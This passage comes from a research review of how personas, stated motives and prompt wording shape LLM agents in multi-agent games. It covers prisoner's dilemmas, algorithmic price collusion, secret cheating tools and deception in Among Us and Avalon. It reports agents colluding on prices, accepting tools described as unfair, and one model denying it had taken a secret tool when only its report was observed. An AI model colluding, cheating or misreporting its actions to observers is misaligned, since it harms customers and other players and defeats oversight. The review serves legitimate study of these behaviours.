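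Riedl drew ten personas for each group from a set of 20. As noted earlier, a group's success did not detectably depend on which personas it had (F = 1.217, p = 0.239). The F statistic compares the variation that a set of factors explains with the variation left over, adjusting for the number of factors, and it tends to be near 1 if the factors have no effect.

One persona was a Serbian quantum computing engineer in Berlin who likes classical music, a description that gives an agent no obvious reason to guess high or low. The result is therefore weak evidence about whether a ruthless motive affects collusion.

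Having a persona at all did seem to help some models. Riedl ran 100 groups per condition on each of four models, with these success rates:

| Model | Without personas | With personas | Gain |
|---|---|---|---|
| Llama 3.1 8B | 11% | 14% | 3 points |
| Llama 3.1 70B | 53% | 59% | 6 points |
| Gemini 2.0 Flash | 60% | 75% | 15 points |
| Qwen3 235B | 51% | 71% | 20 points |

With 100 groups in each cell, the two smaller gains could easily be due to chance. On GPT-4.1, the model in the main experiment, success did not differ significantly between conditions. Riedl gave the Qwen agents an extra instruction to repeat their last guess if they kept reconsidering it, so comparisons between Qwen and the other models are not exact.

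Without personas, the best and worst models in this game were 49 points apart, far more than any gain from adding personas. But almost all of that gap came from the smallest model, which could barely do the task. Among the other three, the gap was 9 points, less than the gain from personas on either Gemini or Qwen.

### Personas that change words more than actions

A persona can also change how an agent describes itself without changing what it does. *The Personality Illusion* (2025) found that personas reliably shifted the traits models reported on questionnaires but had no consistent effect on behavioral tests of risk-taking and sycophancy (telling people what they want to hear). In *Payoff scaling shapes cooperation in LLM agents across languages* (2026), Qwen and Grok even cooperated more when given a selfish persona than when given a cooperative one.

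These findings make it harder to use the ADHD study by Gonnermann-Müller and colleagues as evidence about behavior, because it measured how agents described themselves and their day. Even on that outcome, persona accounted for 89.5% of the variance in observer ratings in single-turn conversations but 80.3% in 18-turn ones, while the model's share was 2.6% and 4.0% respectively. The model's tendencies may show more as a conversation goes on, but in this study their influence remained minor.

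A weak persona effect doesn't imply a strong model effect, because something else may matter more than both. In *The Story Shapes the Agent*, Wang, Lester and Srivastava (2026) built three investigation games with the same kinds of moves and sequence of stages but different stories: a disease outbreak, an IT fault and a jewel theft. They ran ten personas on three models, with one agent per session. The story explained 5 to 31 times as much variance as the persona in how often agents read documents, talked to characters or ran tests.

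All three models followed the same pattern across the stories. They read most in the IT game, talked most in the disease game and tested most in the theft game. This is some evidence against the view that each model has its own stable tendencies, although the researchers analyzed the models separately and so did not measure how much of the variation in behavior came from the model. Personas also made a large difference within a single story, with Llama's success rate in the disease game ranging from 0% to 100% across personas.

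The personas with the most consistent effects across stories were those that suggested a specific action. An agent that "prefers learning through conversation" talked more in every game, whereas one described as a high-level thinker showed no consistent pattern. When Wang and colleagues removed the action words from one of the consistent personas but kept its psychological content, its consistency across stories fell by 95%. The Moltbook personas in Roytburg and Ippolito's networks consisted of biographies and old posts, which mostly describe interests and contain few instructions to act. The small share of the variance they explained may therefore be weaker evidence about personas with instructions to deceive or punish.

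## The case that persona effects depend on the model and the task

The third view holds that a persona's effect depends on the model and the task, and that these statistical interactions are too large to ignore. Suppose a developer reads that a ruthless persona raised collusion by 40 points in someone else's experiment. On this view, she can't use that figure to predict how the persona would affect her own agents, because a different model or task could shrink, enlarge or reverse the effect.

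In the weak version of this view, the model and the task change the size of a persona's effect but not its direction, so a developer could still learn from a test on one model which personas to worry about. In the strong version, the direction changes too, which would make the test nearly useless for any other model. Agreeableness is the best trait for deciding between the two versions because several groups of researchers have tested it on different models and tasks.

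### Agreeableness in a repeated prisoner's dilemma

In *Effects of personality steering on cooperative behavior in Large Language Model agents*, Sakai, Yokoyama and colleagues (2026) gave Big Five profiles to three successive OpenAI models (GPT-3.5-turbo, GPT-4o and GPT-5). The five traits are openness (curiosity and creativity), conscientiousness (organization and discipline), extraversion (sociability), agreeableness (trust and concern for others) and neuroticism (proneness to worry).

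In each round, two players simultaneously choose to cooperate or defect, which earns them the same points as splitting or stealing in the split-or-steal game. A game lasts 10 rounds, and each model played 100 trials per condition against five simple programs. One program always cooperates, one always defects and one chooses at random. The other two are "tit-for-tat", which copies the agent's last move, and "grim trigger", which cooperates until the agent defects once and then always defects. Unlike the partner in the split-or-steal experiment, these programs follow the same rules against every persona.

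The researchers had each model fill in a 44-item personality questionnaire 20 times. All three models scored about 4.3 out of 5 for agreeableness, compared with a human average of 3.7. They then wrote ten profiles for each model. Each profile set one trait to 1 or 5 and kept the other four at the model's average scores.

| Trait changed | GPT-3.5-turbo | GPT-4o | GPT-5 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Agreeableness at 1 | Less cooperation than with any other trait at 1, against every opponent | 0% cooperation against every opponent | 0% cooperation against every opponent |
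| Agreeableness at 5 | Similar to the other profiles | Most cooperation with the defecting and random programs, and the lowest payoff | More cooperation, but a smaller rise than GPT-4o's with those two programs |
| Extraversion at 1 | Slightly less cooperation with the defecting and random programs | Minimal effect | Little change |
| Other three traits | Limited effect | Minimal effect | Little change |

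The drop to 0% went against the agents' instructions to earn as many points as possible in the long run. An agent that always defects against tit-for-tat earns 14 points over ten rounds, compared with 30 for one that always cooperates.

High agreeableness had a smaller effect in newer models, at least with opponents that exploit cooperation. The same pattern appeared when each model was given its own measured profile. GPT-3.5-turbo and GPT-4o cooperated more with the random and always-defecting programs, and earned less. GPT-5 cooperated almost fully with the programs that rewarded cooperation, but its behavior toward the always-defecting program hardly changed.

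Sakai and colleagues take this as a sign that better strategic reasoning limits a persona's effect. That may be right, but they ran GPT-5 with its reasoning set to minimal, so the experiment is a poor test of the idea. All three models also come from one developer.

Agreeableness may have had the largest effect partly because of how the profiles were worded. The profile for an agreeableness score of 1 described the agent as highly competitive and "strongly prioritizing self-interest", which in this game is close to an instruction to defect. The low-conscientiousness profile described a spontaneous, flexible agent, which doesn't suggest any particular move. The models also started at 4.3 on the 1-to-5 scale, so a profile could lower the score by up to 3.3 points but raise it by only 0.7.

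These results support the weak version of the view. Agreeableness pushed all three models in the same direction, and the models differed mainly in how vulnerable to exploitation a high agreeableness score made them.

### Disagreeable agents in coding, research and bargaining

*When Does Personality Composition Matter for Multi-Agent LLM Teams?* (Keluskar, Bhattacharjee and Liu, 2026) varied both the task and the model. Depending on the task, three agents wrote a computer game together, five agents developed a research idea, or a buyer and a seller haggled over a product. In the main experiment, every agent in a team had the same persona. The low-agreeableness prompt was a list of adjectives that began "very unkind, very uncooperative, very selfish".

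The researchers had a language model label each part of a message as a question, disagreement, suggestion or acknowledgment. In coding teams without a persona, acknowledgments made up 23% to 56% of the labeled parts, depending on the model. With disagreeable agents, they fell to 5–7% in all four models. Disagreements rose from at most 2% to about half for Claude Sonnet 4, GPT-4o and Grok-3, while DeepSeek V3.1 mostly made more suggestions instead.

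The table compares results without a persona, with the hostile adjectives, and with more neutral wording. Coding and research scores count the milestones the team reached, as judged by a language model. Bargaining scores are the share of negotiations that ended in a deal.

| Task | Model | No persona | Hostile adjectives | Neutral wording |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Coding | GPT-4o | 11.1 | 9.5 | 10.6 |
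| Coding | Grok-3 | 14.2 | 10.9 | 11.9 |
| Coding | DeepSeek V3.1 | 12.1 | 8.8 | 8.2 |
| Coding | Claude Sonnet 4 | 12.1 | 12.4 | 10.0 |
| Research | GPT-4o | 10.5 | 3.5 | 8.9 |
| Research | Grok-3 | 17.0 | 11.8 | 12.4 |
| Research | DeepSeek V3.1 | 9.8 | 5.8 | 6.1 |
| Research | Claude Sonnet 4 | 10.5 | 10.8 | 12.8 |
| Bargaining | GPT-4o | 37% | 1% | 16% |
| Bargaining | DeepSeek V3.1 | 18% | 0% | 7% |
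| Bargaining | Claude Sonnet 4 | 31% | 0% | 10% |

(Baselines differ a little between the paper's own tables. Claude's deal rate without a persona is 40% in one of them.)

Keluskar and colleagues conclude that the effect depends on the task. They argue that code has to satisfy fixed rules however rudely the programmers talk, whereas a research discussion depends on agents building on one another's proposals. The Claude coding teams reached as many milestones as before, even though one disagreeable Claude agent called a teammate an "incompetent fool".

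The contrast between coding and research is less clear than that conclusion suggests. It is large for GPT-4o, which lost 14% of its milestones in coding and 66% in research. Grok's losses were more similar, at 23% and 30%, and its coding loss was statistically significant. Claude lost nothing in either task. The coding experiment also used only five tasks, and its estimates are imprecise. For GPT-4o, the confidence interval for the standardized difference in coding runs from a small gain to a loss of 1.46, slightly larger than the 1.41 loss measured in research.

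The researchers also report that code quality did not fall, but GPT-4o's could not have fallen, because its code scored 1 out of 5, the lowest possible score, in every run without a persona.

The largest effect is in bargaining, where disagreeable personas almost eliminated deals in all three models that had made any. Grok never reached a deal under any condition, so no persona could have reduced its rate. To check whether the agents were simply refusing to trade, the researchers told another set of agents never to accept an offer. Disagreeable GPT-4o agents still haggled, even though they rarely made a deal. They moved away from their opening price in 90% of negotiations, compared with 95% for agents without a persona and 63% for those told never to accept.

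Even within one task and model, the effect varied with which agent had the persona. A GPT-4o team with one disagreeable agent reached 9.7 research milestones if that agent came first and 4.2 if it came second. The researchers call this part a pilot, and some of its results look like noise. For example, one disagreeable agent in second place hurt Grok's coding more than a whole team of disagreeable agents did.

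### What remains without the hostile adjectives

Words such as "unkind" and "cold" describe a disagreeable person, but they are also insults, so a model might react to the hostility of the prompt rather than to the trait. Keluskar and colleagues therefore wrote a neutral version describing an agent as direct, candid, independent-minded, skeptical of consensus and more interested in efficiency than diplomacy.

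Coding teams on GPT-4o, Grok and DeepSeek all had almost the same low share of acknowledgments when their personas used the hostile adjectives, but the models differed under the neutral wording. Grok's agents communicated just as they did without a persona, GPT-4o's changed slightly, and the share of acknowledgments among DeepSeek's fell from 32% to 11%. On research tasks, switching from the hostile to the neutral wording restored about three-quarters of the milestones GPT-4o had lost, but only about a tenth of those Grok and DeepSeek had lost.

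The researchers' explanation is that the hostile adjectives trigger a reaction related to safety training that the models share. Without those adjectives, each model has to work out how a candid skeptic would behave, and its answer presumably depends on its own training. They did not test this directly. A simpler possibility is that the two prompts describe different people, since the neutral version drops "selfish" and "uncooperative" along with the insults, and a candid person need not be either.

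The remaining effect also depends less on the model in bargaining than in research. The neutral wording lowered the deal rate by 21 percentage points for GPT-4o and Claude and by 11 for DeepSeek, but much of this difference arises because DeepSeek made fewer deals to begin with. The deal rate fell to 43% of its original level for GPT-4o, 39% for DeepSeek and 32% for Claude.

### One model with different amounts of memory

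A persona's effect can also change a great deal even when the model and the rules of the game stay the same. In *How Memory Can Affect Collective and Cooperative Behaviors*, Hishiki, Arita and Suzuki (2026) placed 100 agents running on Google's Gemini 2.0 Flash in a two-dimensional space. At each of 500 steps, every agent moved and played a prisoner's dilemma with its neighbors, with closer neighbors counting for more. Each agent had its own random Big Five scores, centered on those of an average person.

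When agents could see their last encounter with each neighbor, agreeableness correlated with cooperation at 0.55, accounting for about 30% of the variation in cooperation between agents. Neuroticism correlated more weakly, at −0.23. These figures describe which agents within a population cooperated more. To see how personas affected the whole population, the researchers reran the simulation without personas.

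| Past encounters shown | Cooperation with personas | Cooperation without personas | Difference |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 90% | 96% | 6 points |
| 1 | 26% | 83% | 57 points |
| 2 | 14% | 75% | 61 points |
| 3 | 8% | 51% | 43 points |

The same kind of persona on the same model reduced cooperation by 6 or 61 points, depending on how much history the agents could see. Hishiki and colleagues suggest that a few disagreeable or anxious agents defect early, and that memory then spreads distrust through the population. A persona that directly influences only some agents could therefore change the behavior of nearly all of them.

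The personas may also have made the average agent less agreeable than Gemini is by default, which would lower cooperation even without any spread of distrust. Testing a population of identical, average personas would separate the two explanations. The researchers ran ten trials per condition with personas but only three without, and they withdrew earlier results from a second model, Gemma 3, pending validation.

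A persona's format can matter as much as memory. *From Caricature to Collective Artifact* (2026) cites work in which cooperation changed by up to 76 points when researchers wrote the same personas as a bullet list instead of prose.

### Changing personality inside the model

A prompt that describes an agent as selfish may make it act selfishly simply because the model follows instructions. Ong, Lye and colleagues (2025) changed the model's activations (the numbers it computes at each layer as it processes text) rather than the prompt, in *Identifying Cooperative Personalities in Multi-agent Contexts through Personality Steering with Representation Engineering*.

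To find the numbers that correspond to a trait, the researchers gave the model pairs of prompts that differed only in a prefix. For example, one prefix described the model's personality as 100% agreeable and the other as 0%. They recorded the model's activations for both prompts, subtracted one set from the other, and extracted the main direction in which the pairs differed. During the game, they multiplied that direction by 3.5 and added it to the activations in the model's middle layers each time the model produced a token (a word or part of a word).

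They did this with Mistral-Nemo, a model with 12 billion parameters, in a ten-round prisoner's dilemma. An increase in agreeableness had these effects on the median game:

| Behavior | Unchanged model | More agreeable |
|---|---|---|
| Cooperates with an opponent that always defects | 0% | 44% |
| Cooperates when the opponent returns to cooperation | 0% | 75% |
| Defects after the opponent defects | 100% | 25% |
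| Announces one move and makes the other, with an altruistic opponent | 70% | 0% |
| Announces one move and makes the other, with a selfish opponent | 70% | 10% |

When both players were more agreeable, their total prison time, the penalty in this version, was 60% lower. But agreeable players tended to do worse than their opponents, the same trade-off that Sakai and colleagues found in GPT-3.5-turbo and GPT-4o.

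The experiment makes it harder to dismiss personality effects as mere obedience to the prompt. But wording may still matter, because the researchers found the direction using prompts that named the trait. If the model associates "agreeable" with "cooperative", the direction may carry that association too.

Ong and colleagues tried the method on only one model, so they could not measure whether its effect depends on the model. They did find a wide gap between unmodified models, with median cooperation of 70% for Llama-3.1-8B and 10% for Gemma2-9B. Comparing the method's effect across models would also require a common unit, because each model has its own internal directions and there is no reason to think that a multiplier of 3.5 changes agreeableness by the same amount in two models.

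### Whether the view explains the rival results

In the environmental policy game, the interaction accounted for about a third of the variation in the tragedy scenarios with visible payoffs, so the third view fits those results well, but it does less to explain them. Manoranjan and Gaikwad sort their models into three profiles: Qwen changes with the framing, Mistral becomes erratic and Llama stays almost constant. Three profiles for four models come close to restating the data, and they don't help predict which profile a fifth model would have.

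The social network results support this case less well. Roytburg and Ippolito treated comments per post as the sum of separate effects for persona, model and run, with no term for combinations of persona and model. These effects left 51–59% of the variation unexplained. An interaction between persona and model could account for some of that, as could chance.

There is also some evidence against a strong interaction between persona and model. When the researchers swapped models between groups of personas, gpt-oss kept attracting comments and Magistral kept losing them. The general appeal of these two models did not depend on which personas they had, though individual personas might still suit one model better than another.

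The model's effect depended on the setting. Under the standard rules, Qwen agents commented on gpt-oss posts 19% more than chance would predict. When Roytburg and Ippolito made the order of posts in each agent's feed nearly random, the figure rose to 35%. When every agent saw the same fixed order, it fell to −3%. A model's effect, like a persona's, therefore has no fixed size, which counts against claims that either one matters more.

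The view that persona effects depend on the model and the task can explain results only if it includes rules for when a persona will have a large effect. One possible rule is that a persona can move a model only as far as its starting point allows. This explains much of the bargaining data and the weak effect of high agreeableness on models that are already agreeable. It doesn't explain the environmental game, where Llama's tragedy rate was zero without personas and stayed at zero with them, despite having plenty of room to rise.

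Another possible explanation is that a persona matters more when its text points to one of the available actions. Wang and colleagues found this in their investigation games, and it would explain why agreeableness matters more than the other traits in a game about cooperation. It may also explain part of the disagreement between the first two views, since the activist's persona in the environmental game points to an action and the Moltbook biographies mostly do not. This rule helps predict which personas and tasks will produce large effects, but it can't explain why two models respond differently to the same text.

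The direction of the effect seems fairly predictable for agreeableness, contrary to the strong version of this view. Agents with more agreeable personas cooperated more or made more deals when they ran on OpenAI's models, Claude, DeepSeek, Gemini and Mistral-Nemo, though the size of the change varied widely. There are exceptions, such as the Qwen and Grok agents that cooperated more when given a selfish persona than when given a cooperative one.

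Some reversals may also follow a pattern that holds across models. In *Diverse Minds, Divided Networks?*, Bin Tareaf (2026) simulated societies of 100 agents that argued about politics. Greater openness increased polarization when the agents were disagreeable and reduced it when they were agreeable. This reversal appeared in two families of models, although a few runs drove the estimate for the main family. A developer who knew how agreeable the agents were could have predicted whether greater openness would increase or reduce polarization.

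## Collusion: how far stated motives move it

Two sellers who cooperate to keep prices high do so at their customers' expense. The cooperation that agreeable personas encourage in a prisoner's dilemma would therefore count as collusion in a market, so a more agreeable persona is not necessarily safer. The pricing experiments below vary the goal given to the agents, or the advice that comes with it, but not their personality.

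The results are harder to classify because a sentence such as "maximize profit in the long run" could be part of a persona or a plain instruction that any competent agent would follow.

### Prices above the competitive level

In the usual experiment, two agents sell similar products and set their prices simultaneously each round. They see past prices and their own sales and profit, but cannot exchange messages. Each unit costs them $1.

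The competitive price is the Nash equilibrium of a single round. In this market, it satisfies a short formula:

price = 1 + 0.25 / (1 − share)

The 0.25 is a setting for how readily customers switch between products, and "share" is the fraction of customers the price-setter has. Two competing sellers have 47% each, so each charges 1 + 0.25/0.53, or about $1.47. A single owner of both firms would count both sets of customers, 73% in total, and charge about $1.93. The owner charges more because some customers who abandon one of its products buy the other.

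Economists call prices above $1.47 supracompetitive. They are a sign of collusion rather than proof of it, since an agent might simply price badly.

Fish, Gonczarowski and Shorrer (2024), in *Algorithmic Collusion by Large Language Models*, ran this experiment with GPT-4 and two versions of the opening instructions. Both versions told the agent to maximize long-run profit, and neither mentioned collusion or price wars. One added that the agent should not do anything to undermine profitability. The other encouraged risky or aggressive experiments and pointed out that a seller who undercuts its rival usually sells more.

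Prices rose above the competitive level under both versions, but they were higher under the first, where profits came close to what a single owner would earn. A later revision of the paper reports that the results also hold for GPT-5.2, a much newer model.

Fish and colleagues also tested whether the agents' written reasoning affected their prices. They rewound a simulation, replaced an agent's notes with a passage about avoiding a price war, taken from another run, and had the agent set its price again. Its price rose substantially. This is better evidence than the notes alone, since the agent might have chosen the same price without writing them.

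The two versions give different advice but state the same motive. The experiment therefore shows that a few words can change how far agents collude, but it does not measure the effect of changing the stated motive.

### Patience and model size

Keppo, Li and colleagues (2025), in *On the Fragility of AI Agent Collusion*, changed the goal itself by including a discount factor in each prompt. This factor sets how much a dollar of profit in the next round is worth now. Patient agents had a factor of 0.95, so that dollar was worth 95 cents. Impatient agents had a factor of 0, so only profit in the current round counted.

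An invented example shows why patience should matter. Each seller earns 10 per round while both keep prices high, 6 when both compete, and 14 when it alone cuts its price. If one price cut leads to permanent competition, a seller that cuts its price gains 4 once and loses 4 in every later round. Colluding is at least as profitable as cutting the price if the discount factor, which measures the seller's patience, is at least (14 − 10)/(14 − 6), or 0.5.

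The main experiments used a 32-billion-parameter model that DeepSeek built on Alibaba's Qwen, with ten runs per condition. Two patient agents settled at an average of $1.80, which is 22% above the competitive price. Two impatient agents settled at the competitive price, and a mixed pair settled 10% above it.

The researchers then returned to two patient agents and switched one of them to a 14-billion-parameter version of the model. The pair took 458 rounds to settle instead of 195, but its price was still 21% above the competitive level. The change in model size lowered the price by 1 percentage point, compared with 12 points for changing one agent's motive.

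This comparison is clean, but the two models are closely related. A second set of runs is a tougher test because it used GPT-5-mini, which comes from a different developer. Two patient GPT-5-mini agents priced 57% above the competitive level, and two impatient ones priced 29% below it.

| Model | Two patient agents | Two impatient agents | Effect of patience |
|---|---|---|---|
| DeepSeek, 32B | +22% | 0% | 22 points |
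| GPT-5-mini | +57% | −29% | 86 points |

The variance split used for the environmental game attributes 74% of the variation between these four cells to patience, 26% to the interaction between patience and model, and less than 1% to the model. The model's share is misleadingly small because GPT-5-mini's prices were 35 points higher than DeepSeek's with patient agents and 29 points lower with impatient ones, so the differences nearly cancel in the average. With patient agents, switching models would have changed the price more than removing patience did for DeepSeek.

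GPT-5-mini's range also reflects a good deal of bad pricing. Its impatient agents charged $1.05, barely above cost, when an impatient seller that understood the market would charge $1.47. The patient pair charged $2.31, well above what a single owner would charge. Under the study's demand formula, that price earns each seller only about 7% more than competition would, while DeepSeek's lower price of $1.80 earns 47% more.

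Keppo and colleagues also told GPT-5-mini agents to avoid collusion, without explaining how. The patient pair's price fell from 57% above the competitive level to 29% below it, the same level impatient agents reached without the instruction. The researchers ran only five simulations per condition, but the gap is too wide to be chance. The instruction overcorrected, since a real firm could not survive for long at those prices.

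### Advice and warnings

Garra (2026), in *Mitigating Emergent Collusion in LLM Pricing Agents*, used DeepSeek-V3.1 to repeat Fish and colleagues' comparison. The average price was $1.73 with the prompt about protecting profitability, which is 17% above the competitive price, and $1.40 with the prompt about undercutting, which is 5% below it. The undercutting prompt therefore eliminated supracompetitive pricing on average, which it had not done for GPT-4.

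Garra then added a warning that someone was monitoring the market. With the profitability prompt, the price fell from 17% to 7% above the competitive level. The gap between the two prompts shrank from 33 cents to 13 and was no longer statistically significant, but seven runs per condition could easily be too few to detect a real difference of that size.

A penalty on profits worked better. Whenever prices stayed above the competitive level, the simulator deducted expected damages from the profit it reported to the agents, without explanation. This lowered the price under the profitability prompt to 2% above the competitive level.

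The pricing results are directly comparable because both studies use the same market. The table gives prices relative to the competitive level.

| Study | Model | Change | Before | After | Difference |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Keppo and colleagues | DeepSeek, 32B | Both agents become impatient | +22% | 0% | −22 points |
| Keppo and colleagues | DeepSeek, 32B | One agent becomes impatient | +22% | +10% | −12 points |
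| Keppo and colleagues | DeepSeek, 32B | One agent moves to the 14B model | +22% | +21% | −1 point |
| Keppo and colleagues | DeepSeek to GPT-5-mini | Both patient agents change model | +22% | +57% | +35 points |
| Keppo and colleagues | GPT-5-mini | Both agents become impatient | +57% | −29% | −86 points |
| Keppo and colleagues | GPT-5-mini | Patient agents receive an order not to collude | +57% | −29% | −86 points |
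| Garra | DeepSeek-V3.1 | Advice shifts from profitability to undercutting | +17% | −5% | −22 points |
| Garra | DeepSeek-V3.1 | Agents receive a warning about monitoring | +17% | +7% | −10 points |

A few words of advice shifted DeepSeek-V3.1's pricing about as much as a complete change of time horizon shifted the smaller DeepSeek model's. Motive therefore has a large effect on pricing, but not clearly a larger one than wording that doesn't change the motive.

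### A secret tool for cheating

Pricing agents can drift into high prices without ever deciding to collude. In *Voluntary Collusion with Secret Tools in Competing LLM Agents*, Zeng and Rudzicz (2026) made collusion an explicit choice. They offered agents a secret tool, told them it was unfair to the other players, and left them free to refuse it.

The agents play one of two four-player games. In Liar's Bar, players lay cards face down, make claims about them and challenge one another's bluffs. In Cleanup, they collect apples that stop growing if nobody cleans the river. One tool is a private message channel between two players. The other is a secret hint that gives both the same strategic advice, such as never challenging each other. An agent that accepts a tool chooses a partner, and the tool works only if the partner also agrees.

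Ten of the twelve models accepted both tools at least 98% of the time. The other two, Qwen2.5-72B and Claude Sonnet 4.5, never accepted either. The four smallest models received 500 offers of each tool and accepted all of them. The remaining eight received 100 offers of each.

The tools caused harm when the researchers let four small open models keep playing with them. In Liar's Bar, the message channel cut the allies' rate of challenging other players from 98% to 31%, and their average score rose from 10.3 to 31.8 points a game. In Cleanup, the channel reduced the average score of the players outside the alliance from 5.5 to 0.3 without significantly raising the allies' own scores.

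### Wording and the refusals

Zeng and Rudzicz next rewrote the offer in neutral terms. The tool was still private and exclusive, but they removed the references to unfairness and to fighting the other players. The two models that had refused before now accepted more often. Claude's acceptance rate rose from 0% to 100% for the channel and to 49% for the hint, while Qwen2.5-72B's rose to 58% and 90%, respectively.

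The models responded to different parts of the wording. When the researchers removed only the word "unfair" and its explanation, Qwen2.5-72B accepted the hint 86% of the time, while Claude still refused everything. Removing only the statement that the game's designer had supplied the tool changed neither model's behavior, but it cut the smaller Qwen2.5-7B's acceptance of the channel from 100% to 0%, perhaps because the designer's involvement had implied permission.

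A warning about the tool's ethics had the opposite effect to neutral wording, reducing acceptance to 0–16% in all eight of the larger and commercially hosted models. Mistral-7B and the two small Llama models still accepted 55–100% of the time.

Zeng and Rudzicz argue that refusal depends on how the offer describes the harm rather than on what the tool does, and the results fit that account well. Claude's original refusals are weak evidence of a concern for fairness, because Claude also refused every tool that was openly available to all players, whereas Qwen2.5-72B accepted them all. A general reluctance to use optional tools would produce the same score as a principled objection to cheating.

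The same reversal appears in newer models. These are acceptance rates from 50 offers per cell:

| Model | Channel, called unfair | Channel, neutral | Hint, called unfair | Hint, neutral |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.6 Sol | 6% | 100% | 68% | 100% |
| GPT-5.5 | 10% | 100% | 28% | 100% |
| Claude Sonnet 5 | 0% | 100% | 0% | 56% |
| Claude Opus 5 | 100% | 100% | 0% | 100% |

For the channel, the newer models differ by as much as 100 points under the unfair wording but are identical under the neutral one, so a test that used only one wording would find either a huge model effect or none. Mentioning an observer can also matter. Sonnet 5 refused every neutral offer once the prompt referred to an external evaluator, even one who could not see its decision.

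### Taking away the motive to win

To test the effect of motive, Zeng and Rudzicz deleted the instructions to maximize survival and points. They kept the rules, the scoring and the description of the tool as unfair in the prompt.

Without the instructions, GPT-4.1's acceptance of the hint fell from 100% to 14%, although it still accepted the channel every time. DeepSeek-R1's acceptance fell to 24% for the hint and 68% for the channel. Gemini 2.5 Flash accepted every offer of both tools, and Claude still refused everything. None of the eight open-weight models in the main comparison changed.

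When instructed to win, GPT-4.1 often acknowledged in its explanations that the tool was unfair but accepted it anyway for the strategic benefit. In a separate sample of 20 offers without those instructions, it refused 18 times and mentioned fairness each time. The model seems to have recognized the unfairness in both conditions but given it less weight when told to win.

We can compare motive, wording and model by applying the same variance split as before to the published rates for the hint. The first two rows compare the original prompt with the one without the instructions to maximize. The third compares the neutral offer with the one with an ethical warning.

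| Comparison | Motive or wording | Model | Interaction |
|---|---|---|---|
| Motive, all 12 models | 3% | 83% | 14% |
| Motive, the four commercially hosted models | 19% | 60% | 20% |
| Wording, all 12 models | 66% | 20% | 15% |

(Rounding keeps some rows from adding up to 100%.)

Across the twelve models, removing the motive lowered the average acceptance rate from 83% to 70%. Changing the wording from neutral to an ethical warning lowered it from 95% to 21%. In this experiment, wording had the largest effect, followed by the model and then the motive.

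The comparison tests motive somewhat more weakly than it tests the ethical warning. The warning comes close to telling the model which answer is right, whereas an agent whose instructions to win have been deleted can still infer from the scoreboard that it should try to win. A fairer test would replace the motive with its opposite, such as caring equally about every player's score. The choice of models matters too, because four of the twelve are versions of Llama that all behaved alike in this test.

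The mix of models also determined whether alliances formed. GPT-4.1 accepted every hint but picked Claude as its partner 97% of the time, and Claude always declined, so only 3% of GPT-4.1's offers led to a working alliance. Counting only completed alliances would understate how often GPT-4.1 tried to collude.

### Collusion against a shared task

Prices and tool offers work as measures only if the agents compete. In many planned uses, the agents are supposed to be on the same side, for example when they divide up software repairs or arrange patient transfers between hospitals. Nakamura, Kumar and colleagues (2026), in *COLOSSEUM*, measure collusion in such groups by regret, which is the amount of the group's score that a coalition's choices cost it:

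regret = score in normal operation − score with the coalition's choices

Suppose a team normally scores 100 on a scheduling task. Two members privately agree to take the easy jobs, and their choices bring the score down to 80 while everyone else acts as they would have anyway. The regret is the 20-point drop. The researchers count a coalition as collusive if its regret reaches a threshold they set in advance.

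Regret alone can't establish collusion, because two agents that plan badly will also lower the score. Nakamura and colleagues therefore also check whether the coalition's members gained an advantage, and they have a language model read the agents' messages for signs of a plot. They found that messages alone could also mislead, because some agents planned to collude but often didn't act on the plan, which the researchers call "collusion on paper". Agents' own reports are also unreliable. In one of Zeng and Rudzicz's follow-up tests, Claude Sonnet 5 denied having accepted a secret tool every time the observer could see only its report.

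COLOSSEUM is useful for the question of motive because it separates the motive in the prompt from the one that an agent's behavior implies. The researchers represent an agent's goal as a mixture:

(1 − λ) × the group's goal + λ × the coalition's hidden goal

A prompt that mentions only the group's goal sets λ to 0. If the agents still act as though λ were higher, their collusion is unprompted. Nakamura and colleagues gave pairs of agents a secret channel but no hidden goal, and report that most of the nineteen models tested showed some tendency to collude. Because the stated motive was zero for every model, it can't explain any differences between them.

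### Persona or instruction

A motive is arguably part of a persona. People routinely describe one another by what they want, and a character with no wants would give an agent little reason to do anything. Motives are also hard to separate from personality in practice, since prompts for low agreeableness tend to mention selfishness or self-interest. Excluding every text that implied a motive would also exclude much of personality.

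The other answer is that a motive is an instruction. A manager who tells a salesperson to maximize this quarter's revenue assigns a task without changing the salesperson's character. Keppo and colleagues treat patience this way. They check that the stated time horizon moves prices in the direction economic theory predicts, because an agent that ignored it would be failing at its job. On this view, the large effect of patience mostly shows that models follow instructions.

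It is reasonable to separate instructions from motive personas by how much the text leaves the model to work out. An order not to collude names the outcome that the experimenters are measuring, so it is an instruction. But nobody told the patient agents to keep prices high; they arrived at that as a way to serve their goal. Similarly, GPT-4.1 had instructions to win but none to cheat. Both results count as effects of a motive persona, though a very thin one.

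Even a sparse description can affect behavior in ways it doesn't literally specify. GPT-5-mini agents described as impatient charged much less than the price that would maximize immediate profit. The model may have associated the description with cut-throat competition, or it may have misjudged demand, but prices alone don't show which.

The choice between these answers matters because Keppo and colleagues, Garra, and Zeng and Rudzicz did not vary personality or occupation. Their agents were all sellers or players with no temperament or biography. If a motive is only an instruction, none of their results is a persona effect. A direct test would keep the profit goal fixed and give the sellers different temperaments. The result is hard to predict even for a warm, considerate seller, which might keep prices high to avoid harming its rival or low to avoid harming its customers.

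## Deception: persona effects set against differences between models

The pricing experiments left out temperament. Research on deception includes it more often, but much of that research uses games in which some players have to lie, which makes the effect of a persona hard to isolate. A typical example is *Among Us*, a video game that several groups have rebuilt in text. Most players are crewmates who do chores on a spaceship, and the rest are impostors, who win by killing crewmates without getting caught. Impostors have to hide what they are doing whatever temperament they are assigned.

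"Impostor" is a role, because the rules attach a goal and some powers to it. An assigned persona describes the character who fills the role. If an experiment changes both at once, researchers can mistake the role's effect for the persona's.

### Roles that look like personalities

Agents can mistake behavior that comes from a player's role for the player's personality. In *Trust, Lies, and Long Memories* (2026), agents played repeated games of Avalon, where a secret evil minority sabotages the group's missions, and could remember earlier games. They described the same player as "subtle" when it had an evil role and "straightforward" when it had a good one.

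The role may change an agent's speech less than those descriptions suggest. In *Deception and Communication in Autonomous Multi-Agent Systems*, Milkowski and Weninger (2026) ran 1,100 games of *Among Us* using Llama 3.2 agents without personas. Agents in both roles mostly told one another what to do next, and impostors offered only slightly more explanations and denials. Impostors usually deceived by being vague, and outright lies were rare. Deception increased under social pressure but was not reliably linked to winning.

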